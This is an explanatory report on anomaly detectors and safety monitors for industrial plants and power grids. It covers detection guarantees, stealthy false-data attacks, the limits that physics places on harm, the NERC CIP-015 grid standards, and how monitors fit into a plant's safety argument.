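*OT-DETECT* (Das and Ganguly, 2026) assumes a linear plant with an observer, a model that runs alongside the plant and predicts its measurements. The method uses residuals collected during normal operation and under attack. Real residuals will differ somewhat from these samples, so the method finds the pair of distributions, one near each sample, that would be hardest to tell apart. Each new residual gets a positive score if it fits the attack distribution better than the normal one, and a negative score if it fits worse. The monitor keeps a running total of these scores that never drops below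 zero, and raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold h.

If the score does not tend to rise in normal operation and its random variation is limited, then

chance of a false alarm within T readings ≤ 2 exp(−h² / 8V)

where V is the sum of the T readings' variances (strictly, of upper limits on their variation). After an attack starts,

chance that the delay is at least d readings ≤ exp(θh − c·d)

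where θ and c are positive numbers that depend on how strongly and consistently the attack raises the score.

Suppose the monitor takes one reading a second and the score's standard deviation is 1. To keep the chance of a false alarm in an hour to 1%, the threshold h must be 391. If a fault then raises the score by 1 per reading on average, with the same variation, θ = 0.1 gives c = 0.095, and the monitor will raise an alarm within 460 seconds with 99% probability. If the fault raises the score by only 0.5 per reading, the time roughly doubles, to about 970 seconds. If it doesn't raise the score at all, no positive c exists, so detection is not guaranteed. The false alarm limit also weakens with time. Over a whole day, the same threshold gives a limit of 160%, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 100%.

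Das and Ganguly tested the method on a simulated process with four water tanks, using 150 normal and 100 attacked residuals for training. The table shows how the threshold affected the results for two attacks of different strength. An alarm counts as false if it came before the attack began.

| Threshold | Weaker attack: average delay (time steps) | Weaker attack: runs with a false alarm | Stronger attack: average delay (time steps) | Stronger attack: runs with a false alarm |
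|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 46 | 6% | 2 | 10% |
| 50 | 279 | 0% | 8 | 0% |
| 80 | 521 | 0% | 11 | 0% |

The method requires examples of the attack, but not a formula for it. If a new fault's residuals looked more like the normal sample than the attack sample, the total would fall and the delay guarantee would not apply.

*Algorithmic detection of false data injection attacks in cyber-physical systems* (Das, Ghosh and Chatterjee, 2025) presents AD-CPS, an algorithm that needs no examples of attacks. It compares each reading with what the plant's equations predict from the two previous readings. The paper assumes that the plant is linear and stable, that its equations are known, and that extreme noise is rare. The false alarm guarantee also requires the two previous readings to be free of attack.

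Das and colleagues can guarantee a low miss rate only for attacks above a certain size, which is the alarm threshold plus an allowance for noise. Their guarantee for principal component analysis is similar, except that the allowance covers nearly all noise instead of all of it. Suppose a temperature prediction has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.2 °C and the threshold is 1 °C. The monitor would miss a sudden error of 1.6 °C about once in 740 readings, and one of 0.9 °C about 69% of the time. Das and colleagues write that nothing meaningful can be proved about misses without such a restriction, and they leave attackers who stay below the threshold for later work.

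The proof gives impractically high thresholds. It relies on a constant greater than 80, so even for a single measured variable and a 1% error setting, the threshold is more than 600 times the standard deviation of the noise. Das and colleagues rescale the threshold for practical use, but the guarantee on missed detections does not automatically apply to the new value.

In three simulated trials with a pendulum balanced on a cart, a version of AD-CPS flagged 82% to 86% of the time steps under attack and raised false alarms on 1% to 2% of the others. A standard method for quick attack detection flagged 30% to 48% of those under attack. The version of AD-CPS tested works with partial, noisy measurements, whereas the proofs assume that the monitor can measure the plant's full state.

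### Why no guarantee covers every fault

Any useful detector accepts some readings as normal, so it will always miss a fault that produces only those readings. A detector can avoid this only by raising an alarm on every reading. No useful detector can therefore have a guaranteed detection rate above zero for every conceivable fault, however much data it trains on.

Even perfect knowledge of normal operation does not guarantee that a detector will catch unseen faults. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, prove that for practically any anomaly score there are abnormal distributions that the detector flags exactly as often as normal data. Suppose a monitor calculates the score a² + b² from two independent residuals, a and b, each equally likely to be positive or negative. Then a fault makes both residuals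 always positive without changing their sizes. The score has the same distribution as before, so a monitor with a false alarm rate of 0.1% flags 0.1% of the faulty readings. An engineer who looked at a page of these residuals would notice that they were all positive and could add a test for that. But the new score would still flag some other abnormal distributions only as often as normal data, and so would a score calculated from a whole hour of readings.

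Zhang and colleagues also show that if a fault can produce some of the same readings as normal operation, no test can separate the two perfectly. They conclude that anyone who evaluates a detector has to specify which abnormal data matter.

More training data can't solve this problem in general. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Fang, Li and colleagues proved that if every distribution is allowed, no algorithm trained only on normal data can approach the best possible error rate for every kind of abnormal data as the training data grow. For some families of models, this is true even if normal and abnormal data never overlap. Without overlap, standard neural networks can succeed only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital sensors have a finite number of readings, but 42 features of 16 bits each have about 10²⁰² combinations, so this exception probably doesn't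 help in practice.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, find these results too pessimistic. Several of the negative results become positive if the amount of data needed is allowed to differ from one problem to another. This is more encouraging for people who design detectors than for those who certify them, because an engineer who doesn't know what the fault will look like may not be able to tell how much data is enough.

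Another reply is that physics restricts which faults can occur. A leak can't create water, and a damaged bearing can vibrate only in certain patterns. A fault that changes the signs of two residuals but keeps their sizes can be constructed mathematically, but it may never occur in a real plant. Fang and colleagues also accept that the conditions of their theorems may not hold in practice, and they recommend different algorithms for different settings instead of a universal one.

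Conservation of mass can guarantee that a monitor will detect some unseen faults. Suppose flow meters at the two ends of a pipe normally agree to within 1 litre a minute, and the monitor raises an alarm when they differ by more than that. As long as both meters still work, any leak of more than 2 litres a minute between them will trigger the alarm, whether the cause is corrosion, a cracked weld or something nobody has thought of.

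But some physically possible faults look normal, such as a frozen temperature sensor or cooling water that arrives too warm, and the flow meters' guarantee doesn't cover them. The guarantee also doesn't establish the detection coverage, because conservation of mass doesn't determine what share of the plant's future faults will be leaks of more than 2 litres a minute.

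## Attacks on plants and power grids

Detection coverage is an average over faults that occur by chance, but an attacker chooses what to do. In the earlier fault-injection example, the detector caught only 20% of the hardest class of faults, but coverage was 92.8% because that class made up only 5% of faults. An attacker who could produce the same effects and wanted to go unnoticed might use only that class, and the detection rate would then be 20%. The relevant figure for attacks is therefore the lowest detection rate among the actions open to the attacker. This is often close to zero, since every useful detector accepts some readings as normal.

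Redundancy also protects less well against attacks than against random faults. Suppose each of two pressure sensors gives wrong readings on one day in 1,000. If they fail independently, both will be wrong on the same day about once in a million days. But an attacker who has broken into the network that carries both signals might falsify them together, so the one-in-a-million figure no longer applies.

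Testing a detector on held-out recordings of attacks can't show how it would fare against a determined attacker, who may adapt to the detector in a way that a recorded attack can't. Attackers still need access, though, and may know little about the plant, and some attacks are crude enough for a basic check to catch.

Abshari and Sridhar note that distinguishing attacks from faults is often impractical during an incident. The first response to an alarm should therefore be safe in both cases. For example, if a tank's level sensor disagrees with its flow meters, an operator can read a mechanical gauge on the tank before deciding whether to call an instrument technician or the security team.

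### State estimation in the power grid

Grid operators have checked their measurements against a physical model for decades. A control room needs to know the voltage at every substation and the power on every line, but meters are noisy and sometimes fail. State estimation is a calculation that finds the grid condition that best fits all the measurements together. It works because there are more measurements than unknowns. The software chooses the condition that minimises

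J = sum over all meters of ((reading − value implied by the estimate) / standard deviation of the meter's error)²

If J is too large even for the best fit, at least one reading is probably bad. This is the residual test.

Suppose 100 megawatts (MW) enter a substation on line A and leave as 60 MW on line B and 40 MW on line C. Ignoring losses, A must equal B plus C, so there are two unknowns. Each line has a meter whose error has a standard deviation of 1 MW. If meter A reads 103 MW and the other two read correctly, A exceeds B plus C by 3 MW. The best fit moves each reading by 1 MW, to 102, 61 and 41, so J is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. With one more measurement than unknowns, working meters give a J above 6.63 only 1% of the time. If the alarm threshold is set there, a J of 3 raises no alarm. If meter A breaks and reads 110 MW, J rises to 33.3 and the software reports bad data.

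In 2009, Liu, Ning and Reiter showed that false data consistent with the grid model leave the residual unchanged. Such data lie in a blind direction of the model, like the equal drift of three temperature sensors described earlier. A broken meter's readings will almost never be consistent with all the others by chance, so the residual test can detect faulty meters very reliably and still offer no guarantee against an attack.

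### What learned detectors add

A learned detector can use patterns that the grid equations leave out, such as how the load on a line usually changes during the day or follows the load on neighbouring lines. Readings that satisfy every equation can still be very unlikely for the time of day.

Attackers can also learn from data. *Cycle-Space Informed Detection of Autoencoded Blind False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) points out that manipulation is difficult to tell from normal variation when attacker and defender both rely on numerical analysis of the same measurements. Its proposed detector therefore also uses the layout of the power grid, meaning which lines form closed loops, so it depends less on patterns in the measurements.

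A learned grid monitor's high detection rate on known attacks may not carry over to new ones, as in the substation comparison described earlier. *Sherlock* (2025), a dataset for testing intrusion detectors on power grid networks, recommends reporting the number of attacks detected, the number of false alarms and the average time to detection. An alarm that starts before the attack counts as false, and one that starts while the grid is recovering counts as neither a success nor a false alarm. *Sherlock* advises against point-by-point F1 scores, partly because they penalise false alarms too little. Its three measures are much more useful to an operator, but they measure performance only on the attacks in the dataset.

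### Limiting the harm from an undetected attack

Engineers can instead judge a detector by how much harm an attack could do without triggering an alarm. *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues, 2016) proposed this measure, applied at a chosen limit on false alarms. This measure doesn't require a list of attacks or a guess about how often each will occur.

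For example, suppose a monitor uses trustworthy flow meters to predict how much a tank's level will change each minute. The prediction error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 millimetre. The monitor raises an alarm when the reported change differs from the prediction by more than a threshold of 3 millimetres. If an hour passes without an alarm, the reported level has drifted from the predicted level by at most 60 × 3 = 180 millimetres.

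| Threshold | Average time between false alarms | Largest drift in an hour without an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 2 mm | 22 minutes | 120 mm |
| 3 mm | 6 hours | 180 mm |
| 4 mm | 11 days | 240 mm |
| 5 mm | 3.3 years | 300 mm |

The last two columns form a trade-off curve, because a higher threshold reduces false alarms but leaves an attacker more room to cause harm. In the tank example, false alarms become about 700 times rarer between the first row and the third, while the possible drift only doubles. This favourable trade-off depends on prediction errors being normally distributed. Real errors usually include more large values, so the engineer would need a higher threshold to achieve the same time between false alarms. *A Bayesian Nash equilibrium-based moving target defense against stealthy sensor attacks* (2021) describes the same trade-off and proposes changing the threshold at random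 from one period to the next, so that some periods have few false alarms and others limit the possible harm more tightly.

A test with a memory of past errors can reduce both the worst-case drift and the number of false alarms. Suppose the monitor adds up the sizes of the errors, subtracts an allowance of 1 millimetre a minute, never lets the total fall below zero, and raises an alarm when the total passes 5 millimetres. The drift in an hour without an alarm is then at most 60 × 1 + 5 = 65 millimetres, compared with 180 for the 3-millimetre threshold, and false alarms are also rarer. A poster on the 2016 research, *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks in Industrial Control Systems*, plots the worst case in metres and the minutes between false alarms for tests with and without memory.

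Physical limits can reduce how much an attacker gains from a higher alarm threshold. If the inlet pipe can raise the tank's level by at most 2.5 millimetres a minute, the level can't rise by more than 150 millimetres in an hour, whatever the sensor reports. Raising the threshold from 3 to 5 millimetres then reduces false alarms without increasing the worst possible rise.

A protected sensor can help even more. If the tank has a second level gauge on separate wiring that an attacker can't reach, the monitor can raise an alarm whenever the two gauges differ by more than 20 millimetres. An attacker can then hide an error of at most about 20 millimetres, however long the attack lasts, and noise will almost never cause a false alarm.

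At the substation, protected meters on lines B and C are enough to determine both unknowns, so a false reading on line A triggers an alarm once the three readings disagree by more than 4.5 MW. Engineers need at least as many protected measurements as there are unknowns to rule out false data that fit the model perfectly. On a large grid, that requires many meters, so they may have to protect only the areas where false data could do the most damage.

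### Reachable states

For a whole plant, engineers calculate the set of reachable states, which are all the conditions an undetected attack could put the plant in. They start from the plant's present condition, work out every change that its equations allow without an alarm, and repeat this for each later step. If the resulting set contains no unsafe condition, no undetected attack of the modelled kind can put the plant in an unsafe condition.

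How far an undetected attack can push a process from its normal state depends on the plant as well as the detector. Suppose an undetected attack can heat a vessel by at most 0.3 °C a minute, and the vessel loses a tenth of any excess temperature each minute. The excess can never pass 0.3 / 0.1 = 3 °C, because at that point the vessel loses heat as fast as it gains it. The level in a tank does not return to normal on its own, so the error can keep growing until something else stops it.

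*High-Confidence Attack Detection via Wasserstein-Metric Computations* (2020) calculates the false alarm rate and the possible effect of undetected attacks, the two quantities needed for the trade-off curve. *Grounds for Suspicion* (2021) applies the idea to live warnings. Its warning level rises when an undetected attack could make the plant unsafe more easily or sooner. The operator sets two warning levels based on how long precautions take. If an orderly load reduction takes 30 minutes and an emergency shutdown takes five, the first warning should come when damage could be 30 minutes away and the second when it could be five minutes away.

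A limit on harm also covers unseen faults in the same sensors, because a fault can't do more damage than the worst attack the calculation allows. This is probably its greatest advantage over a detection rate. However, the limit is only as reliable as the plant model and the list of what an attacker can't reach. It also assumes that someone responds to the alarm. For a neural detector, the engineer must first calculate which readings it accepts, which requires the difficult proofs described earlier. The limit can also be very pessimistic, because it assumes an attacker who knows everything about the plant and makes no mistakes.

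### The North American grid standard

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes mandatory standards for the grid. In the United States, these standards need approval from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC). NERC's *CIP-015-1* requires utilities to monitor traffic on the internal networks of their most important control systems. FERC approved it in June 2025 in *Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-015-1* (2025), or Order No. 907. Earlier standards concentrated on keeping intruders out, and FERC wanted utilities to detect intruders already inside their networks.

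The standard covers all high-impact control systems, and medium-impact ones that computers outside the security perimeter can reach over a network. FERC also ordered NERC to extend monitoring to systems outside the perimeter that control electronic and physical access. Trade associations objected that monitoring the extra traffic would produce more false positives and tire the staff who handle alerts, but FERC decided the gap was too serious to leave unaddressed.

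The result was CIP-015-2. According to Dragos' *FERC Approves NERC CIP-015-2*, FERC approved it on August 10, 2026. Dragos, which sells network monitors, gives this timetable:

| Deadline | Standard | What utilities must monitor |
|---|---|---|
| October 1, 2028 | CIP-015-1 | Networks inside the perimeter at control centres and their backups |
| October 1, 2029 | CIP-015-2 | Also the access-control systems associated with those centres |
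| October 1, 2030 | CIP-015-2 | Also the remaining medium-impact systems in scope, such as those at substations and power plants |
| October 1, 2031 | CIP-015-2 | Also the access-control systems associated with those sites |

The stated purpose of CIP-015-1 is to improve the probability of detecting anomalous activity. It requires a utility to have "one or more method(s)" for detecting such activity and documents showing that they are in place, but it sets no minimum detection rate or maximum false alarm rate. A utility therefore doesn't violate this requirement simply because its method misses an attack. NERC's *Technical Rationale Project 2025-02 Internal Network Security Monitoring Standard Revision* (2025), which explains the draft of CIP-015-2, confirms that the wording on detection stayed the same. It accepts anomaly detection with any algorithm, including machine learning, and says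 to expect many false positives until staff have tuned the system.

The standard also concerns network traffic rather than whether readings are physically plausible. Utilities don't have to collect data from serial links or from 4–20 milliamp circuits, the analogue wiring that carries many sensor signals. A utility could therefore comply without checking whether its voltages and power flows are consistent with each other.

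There are reasonable grounds for not requiring a detection rate. A required rate would have to specify the attacks it covers, and attackers would not limit themselves to those. Many sites also lack basic monitoring. Dragos found adequate network monitoring in only 46% of the industrial environments it assessed. But without a required rate, compliance is no evidence of how well a monitor works, so a utility that wants to know has to test its monitor or calculate the possible harm itself.

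### Official guidance and the FBI warning

In December 2025, nine security agencies from seven countries published voluntary advice on AI in operational technology, the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its Australian counterpart led the writing. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) advises operators to know how many false positives and false negatives to expect, to compare the false positives with the number of real events, and to decide in advance when poor performance will make them switch back to a system without AI.

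The agencies want operators to test AI away from the working plant first, then on more realistic equipment, including in hardware-in-the-loop tests. They also recommend training staff to check an AI system's output against other sensors or their own senses. They write that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings. They are more open to anomaly detection and expect that experienced operators may come to use it in place of some fixed safety limits. A plant that did this would depend on the detector for safety, but the agencies do not specify how to show that it catches enough faults.

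In their worked example, a fictional company wants AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. The company defines success as 25% less downtime, 15% lower maintenance costs and a 10% improvement in equipment effectiveness. It requires false alarms to be rare but sets no target for the share of failures the system must predict. The only risk listed is replacing equipment too early, although a missed failure could be far more expensive.

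Attacks have meanwhile become more automated. On December 5, 2026, the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had targeted organisations in several critical infrastructure sectors worldwide since at least October. Skinner (2026) reports in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* that the warning also covers ARTEX, an automated hacking tool that attackers have used since at least August against energy and manufacturing companies, among others. The reported concern is break-ins and stolen data, so the warning is not evidence that AI tools are falsifying plant readings. Still, automation makes it easier to attack many targets. If 1,000 plants each had a monitor that caught 95% of such attacks, a campaign against all of them would go unnoticed at about 50.

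*FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the FBI wants organisations to contain AI attacks automatically. Disconnecting a suspicious office computer may set someone's work back an hour, but disconnecting a plant controller could stop production or leave operators without readings. CISA also warns that alarm errors can cause unnecessary downtime or safety incidents. A plant that lets its monitor disconnect equipment therefore needs very few false alarms. Raising the alarm threshold would reduce them, but it would also increase the harm that an undetected attack could do.

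## The monitor's place in a plant's safety argument

Detecting a fault makes a plant safer only if someone or something acts on the alarm in time. Suppose the cooling-water pump serves a reactor that would overheat once in ten years if nobody intervened. To prevent one of these events, the monitor has to be running, the fault has to show in the vibration data, the detector has to flag it, an operator has to start the standby pump, and that pump has to restore cooling before the reactor overheats.

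Say the detector flags 90% of the faults that lead to overheating (a fault that never shows in the data counts as a miss). Operators respond successfully to 90% of those alarms, and the monitor is available 99% of the time. Then

share of events prevented = 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.99 = 80.2%

events left = 0.1 × (1 − 0.802) = 0.0198 a year

That is about one event in 50 years. An estimate based only on the detection rate would be 0.01 a year, or one in 100 years. Even with a perfect detector, slow responses and downtime would leave 0.0109 events a year.

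Each rate has to apply to the dangerous events themselves. If the monitor is off during start-ups, which take up 1% of the year but account for 20% of the dangerous events, it is available for only 80% of those events, and 0.0352 events a year remain.

The time left for a response also depends on what the monitor looks for. *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting* (2024) points out that existing monitors of learned components mostly look for wrong predictions, but a safety monitor must predict a dangerous situation early enough for someone to prevent it.

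### Operators and ignored alarms

The 90% response rate depends partly on how many false alarms the detector raises. Suppose engineers lower the threshold and detection rises from 90% to 95%, but the extra false alarms wear the operators down and their response rate falls to 70%. The monitor then prevents only 66% of events and leaves 0.034 events a year, so the more sensitive detector makes the plant less safe.

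False alarms are common even in favourable tests. *Towards Multi-timescale Online Monitoring of AI Models* (Kaakai and Raffi, 2023) describes a monitor for a Renault factory, where a learned model checks photographs of welds. The monitor raises an alarm when a photograph is too blurred, dark or bright for the model to judge reliably. When a French testing laboratory tried it on 11,000 images, the monitor caught 90% to 100% of the bad ones, depending on the defect, but 21% to 32% of its alarms were false. On a production line where bad images are rare, the share of false alarms would be much higher, as in the pump example at the start.

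Long periods without faults also cause trouble. Kaakai and Raffi expect the human weld inspector's attention to drop because nearly all the welds are good. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) asks engineers to allow for automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine over one's own judgement, whenever they rely on a person as a fallback. A plant could measure its response rate with unannounced drills. By the formula for fault injection, 29 successes in 29 drills would support a rate of at least 90%, if the drills are realistic.

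Software can also ignore alarms. In February 2005, an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London lost two of its four engines because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, explain that the fuel computer in charge could no longer send commands to the pumps. A separate device measured the fuel level and could warn when it was low, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored that alarm unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suspect that the designers wanted to avoid false alarms.

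### Automatic shutdown

A plant can let the monitor shut the reactor down without an operator. If the shutdown works 99% of the time, 0.0118 events a year remain instead of 0.0198.

But the plant then pays for every false alarm. Littlewood and Rushby add up the two kinds of cost, which for a single monitor gives

risk per year = (cost of an accident × dangerous events per year × chance of failing to stop one) + (cost of a needless shutdown × needless shutdowns per year)

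Dangerous events are rare, which keeps the expected savings from automatic intervention small, but nothing similar reduces the expected cost of needless interventions. If an accident costs €10 million and a needless shutdown €100,000, automating the response saves about €80,000 a year in accidents, which is less than the cost of one needless shutdown a year. The balance changes if an accident could kill people, though needless interventions can also be dangerous. *Cyber–Physical Systems* (2026), a tutorial on anomaly detection, calls intervention the riskiest phase because the machine's decision acts directly on the physical world.

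Milder responses are often better. The tutorial's examples include limiting a car to 80 km/h after its anti-skid control fails. At the pump, software could start the standby pump automatically, which does little harm if the alarm is false, while a simple temperature limit triggers the shutdown.

### Failures that the monitor shares

A monitor adds little protection if it fails at the same time as the equipment it checks. For example, if a reactor's temperature controller and its monitor use the same thermometer, and the thermometer sticks at a normal value, the controller lets the reactor heat up and the monitor raises no alarm. Shared training data can cause a similar problem. If engineers trained a controller and its monitor on the same winter recordings, both may fail in the first heatwave.

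Installing a second copy of the monitor protects against a broken computer but not against a design fault, because both copies contain it. *GURU* (2026) reports that software faults are the main concern among the faults identical copies share in nuclear control systems, and that the established defence is to use different designs. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) recommends different algorithms or sensors for the same reason.

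A monitor's effectiveness depends on the system it monitors, even if the monitor has its own sensors and no learned parts. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, tested this with a simulated car. A neural network drove the car, and a conventional program used laser measurements of the surroundings to trigger emergency braking. They saved five versions of the network at successive stages of training and ran each through 2,400 scenarios. They then turned the monitor on and replayed the runs that had ended in a crash, to find what share of the crashes it would have prevented.

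The table compares the second version of the driver with the fifth.

| Traffic | Crashes per km, no monitor | Share the monitor prevents | Crashes per km, with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.50 → 0.29 | 76% → 57% | 0.120 → 0.125 |
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 → 0.32 | 73% → 54% | 0.130 → 0.147 |
| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 → 0.51 | 75% → 60% | 0.173 → 0.204 |
| Twice both | 0.74 → 0.55 | 74% → 60% | 0.192 → 0.220 |

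The extra training made the driver safer on its own but made the car with its monitor less safe in all four kinds of traffic. The driver had learned to avoid many of the situations that the monitor handled well, so a larger share of the remaining situations were hard for the monitor. For the combined crash rate to rise, these hard situations must also have become more frequent. An engineer who assumed that the monitor still prevented the same share of crashes would have underestimated the final crash rate by 39%.

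This is a single training run with a very bad driver, and Terrosi and colleagues offer it only as proof that the effect can happen. The monitor also improved every version of the car, and the fifth version with the monitor was safer than the first. The same reasoning still applies to plants. If a better lubricant prevents most bearing faults, the pump monitor's coverage will drop towards the 40% it achieves on seal leaks, even though the monitor has not changed. The pump will still be safer than before, unless the new lubricant damages the seals.

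### Pairing a complex channel with a simple one

Suppose a plant has two protection systems, either of which can shut it down, and each fails on one demand in 1,000. Multiplying these figures to get one failure in a million demands understates the risk if the same demands are hard for both systems. For example, if all the failures occur on the hardest 1% of demands, each system fails on a tenth of those. Even if the two fail independently on the hard demands, both fail on 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 of all demands, or one in 10,000, which is 100 times the rate obtained by multiplying.

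Littlewood and Rushby found that the probabilities for two systems can be multiplied if one system is very simple. Their work began with the Sizewell B nuclear plant in Britain. Its primary protection system has about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to claim it is free of faults, so it only had to be shown to fail at most once per 1,000 demands. The secondary system is hard-wired and so much simpler that it might contain no design faults.

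Call the complex system A and the simple one B. Let p(A) be the chance that A fails on a random demand, and p(B) the chance that B has any design fault. To be cautious, assume that a faulty B fails every time A does. The pair then fails only if A fails and B is faulty. Whether B has a fault was settled when engineers built it, so knowing that it has one does not change the chance that A fails on a given demand. The chance that the pair fails is therefore at most p(A) × p(B).

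An assessor does not know either number exactly, and a misunderstanding about what the plant needs could affect both systems. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a term C for such common causes:

chance of failure ≤ C + p(A) × p(B)

With C at 10⁻⁵, p(A) at 10⁻³ and p(B) at 10⁻², the limit is 2 × 10⁻⁵. Lowering p(A) and p(B) to 10⁻⁴ each would reduce their product to 10⁻⁸, but C would keep the limit just above 10⁻⁵. In *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues later extended the approach to a simple system that is only "quasi-perfect".

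A learned detector can be system A but not system B, because it is not simple and is known to miss some faults. At the reactor, B could be a relay that cuts the heating at a fixed temperature. The relay needs no model of the fault, so it also protects against unseen faults that overheat the reactor. It does not protect against a fault that causes harm without raising the temperature at its sensor. If the hazard analysis overlooked that kind of harm, C must account for the oversight, and a value of 10⁻⁵ would be far too optimistic.

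### Switching to a simpler controller

Shutting down is not always possible, since a moving vehicle or an aircraft in flight needs a controller at all times. The Simplex architecture, which *GURU* traces to Sha in 2001, handles this by switching controllers. A high-performance controller, often a learned one, normally runs the machine. A monitor checks how close the machine is to the edge of a safe region and hands control to a simpler, verified controller if the machine gets too close. Simplex is the best-known form of runtime assurance, which protects the machine during operation instead of relying only on tests beforehand.

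The switch has to happen while the simple controller can still recover. Suppose a tank overflows at 100 centimetres, its level can rise 2 centimetres a minute, and the simple controller needs five minutes to stop a rise. The switch must happen by 90 centimetres, so the learned controller can never use the top 10. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, try to reduce this loss for mobile robots by choosing among several backup controllers and recalculating the safe region as conditions change. Other designs pass information from the simple controller to the complex one to reduce needless switches, but each link makes the two less independent.

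A Simplex monitor switches to the simple controller when the level reaches 90 centimetres, whatever the reason, so it doesn't have to recognise a fault in the learned controller. This makes it stronger than an anomaly detector against unseen faults in the learned controller. But if the outlet valve jams, the simple controller can't open it either, and if the level sensor sticks, the switch never happens. A learned anomaly detector is more useful against these faults because it may detect that the plant no longer behaves as assumed when the safe region was defined.

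### A safety argument from top to bottom

Regulators and plant owners need to see how all this evidence fits together. A safety argument starts from a claim that the system is acceptably safe in a stated use, divides it into smaller claims and supports each of those with evidence. The University of York's AMLAS method gives a template for learned components. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, illustrate it with software that recognises stop signs. Applied to the pump monitor, its six stages might look like this:

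| Stage | Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The monitor does what the plant's hazard analysis requires of it | Hazard analysis, description of the plant |
| Requirements | Flagging 90% of faults half an hour ahead, at every normal speed and flow, is enough | Expert review, simulation |
| Data | The recordings are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced | Data checks, maintenance records |
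| Learning | The choice of model and settings is sound | Development log, internal tests |
| Verification | The monitor meets the requirement on data its developers never used | Held-out faults, injected faults, proofs |
| Deployment | It still works on the plant's own equipment, and staff will notice if its assumptions stop holding | Integration tests, log of assumptions |

The weakest step is in verification, where AMLAS requires a claim that the test data are sufficient to check the intent of the requirement in real conditions. For stop signs, engineers can list what makes recognition harder, such as rain, fog, glare and damaged signs. They can then add fog until the software fails and compare that level with the fog they expect on the road. There is no similar scale for unseen faults. Tests on held-out and injected faults support the claim for similar faults, and physics supports it for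 a few others, such as large leaks, but for all other faults the engineer can offer only an opinion.

Paterson and colleagues accept that complete coverage is unlikely for most real systems. They also say that AMLAS needs more work before it suits unsupervised learning, which includes many detectors trained only on normal data. The closest published application is probably a wildfire alert system, whose safety argument addresses the hazards of missing a real fire and reporting a false one.

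Claiming credit only for listed faults is more defensible. Hawkins and colleagues allow engineers to set less demanding requirements for a learned component when conventional equipment provides some of the protection. If a fifth of the dangerous events at the reactor come from unlisted faults and the monitor gets no credit for those, its credited detection rate drops from 90% to 72%, and 0.0358 events a year remain. To reach one event in 1,000 years, the relay and other protection would have to reduce that by a factor of 36, compared with 20 if the 90% held for every fault. The share of unlisted faults is itself an estimate, so a cautious assessor would give the monitor even less credit.

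### Drift, retraining and renewed evidence

A safety argument can become invalid without anyone touching the monitor. Stolz, Lüntzel and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency*, studied a simulated vehicle with a learned controller and a safety shield, a program that overrides any command that would bring the vehicle too close to an obstacle. The shield calculates the braking distance as

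mass × speed² / (2 × braking force)

A 1,000-kilogram vehicle moving at 10 metres a second with a braking force of 5,000 newtons needs 10 metres to stop. If wear reduces the force to 4,000 newtons, it needs 12.5 metres, but the shield's formula still gives 10. In the simulations, a shield with outdated assumptions allowed collisions, and updating the assumptions prevented them. Once someone measures the brakes, correcting the shield's formula takes seconds, while a learned controller needs retraining and new tests.

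Operators can watch for drift by tracking how often the monitor raises alarms during healthy running. If the rate rises from one a day to three, the process has probably moved away from the training data. A fall to zero is also suspicious, because a dead sensor can cause it. PETRAS advises operators to reassess a detector periodically against a baseline, document every update and, where feasible, keep training it on new data. However, continued training, like adaptive thresholds, can hide slow faults.

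Each retraining also restarts the count of injected faults, so an operator who claims 95% coverage and retrains the model every month would need to inject at least 12 × 59 = 708 faults a year. Replaying the same recorded faults takes less work, but if engineers keep adjusting the model until it passes, those faults are no longer unseen. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) reports that retraining a controller and its safety check together cut unsafe runs from 42.88% to 0.04% in one simulated system. Both figures come from the same set of starting conditions, so testing from new starting conditions would be a stronger test.

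*Physical AI* (2026), a survey, recommends testing an updated controller together with its monitor and fallback, and the results of Terrosi and colleagues show why separate tests are not enough. Repeating every test after every change would be very expensive, however. Cheng, Doan and colleagues (2022), in *Facilitating Change Implementation for Continuous ML-Safety Assurance*, propose attaching searchable tags to each part of a safety argument, so that software can find the evidence that a change invalidates. Their example is the emergency brake of a driverless factory vehicle. For the pump monitor, a list might start like this:

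| Change | Evidence to renew |
|---|---|
| New vibration sensor | Healthy calibration data, false alarm rate, smallest detectable faults |
| New threshold | Coverage, false alarm rate, operators' response rate |
| Retrained model | All tests of detection and false alarms, on fresh faults where possible |
| New computer or software library | Verification tests, repeated on the new equipment |
| New controller, lubricant or product | List of faults and their frequencies, coverage, healthy calibration data |
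| Fewer operators on a shift | Response drills |

Some changes also affect the hazard analysis at the top of the argument. Paterson and colleagues mention an AI system for diagnosing prostate cancer whose team had to go back to the first stage after its use in clinics revealed hazards the designers had not identified. A fault that nobody had listed should prompt the same review at a plant, even if the monitor caught it.

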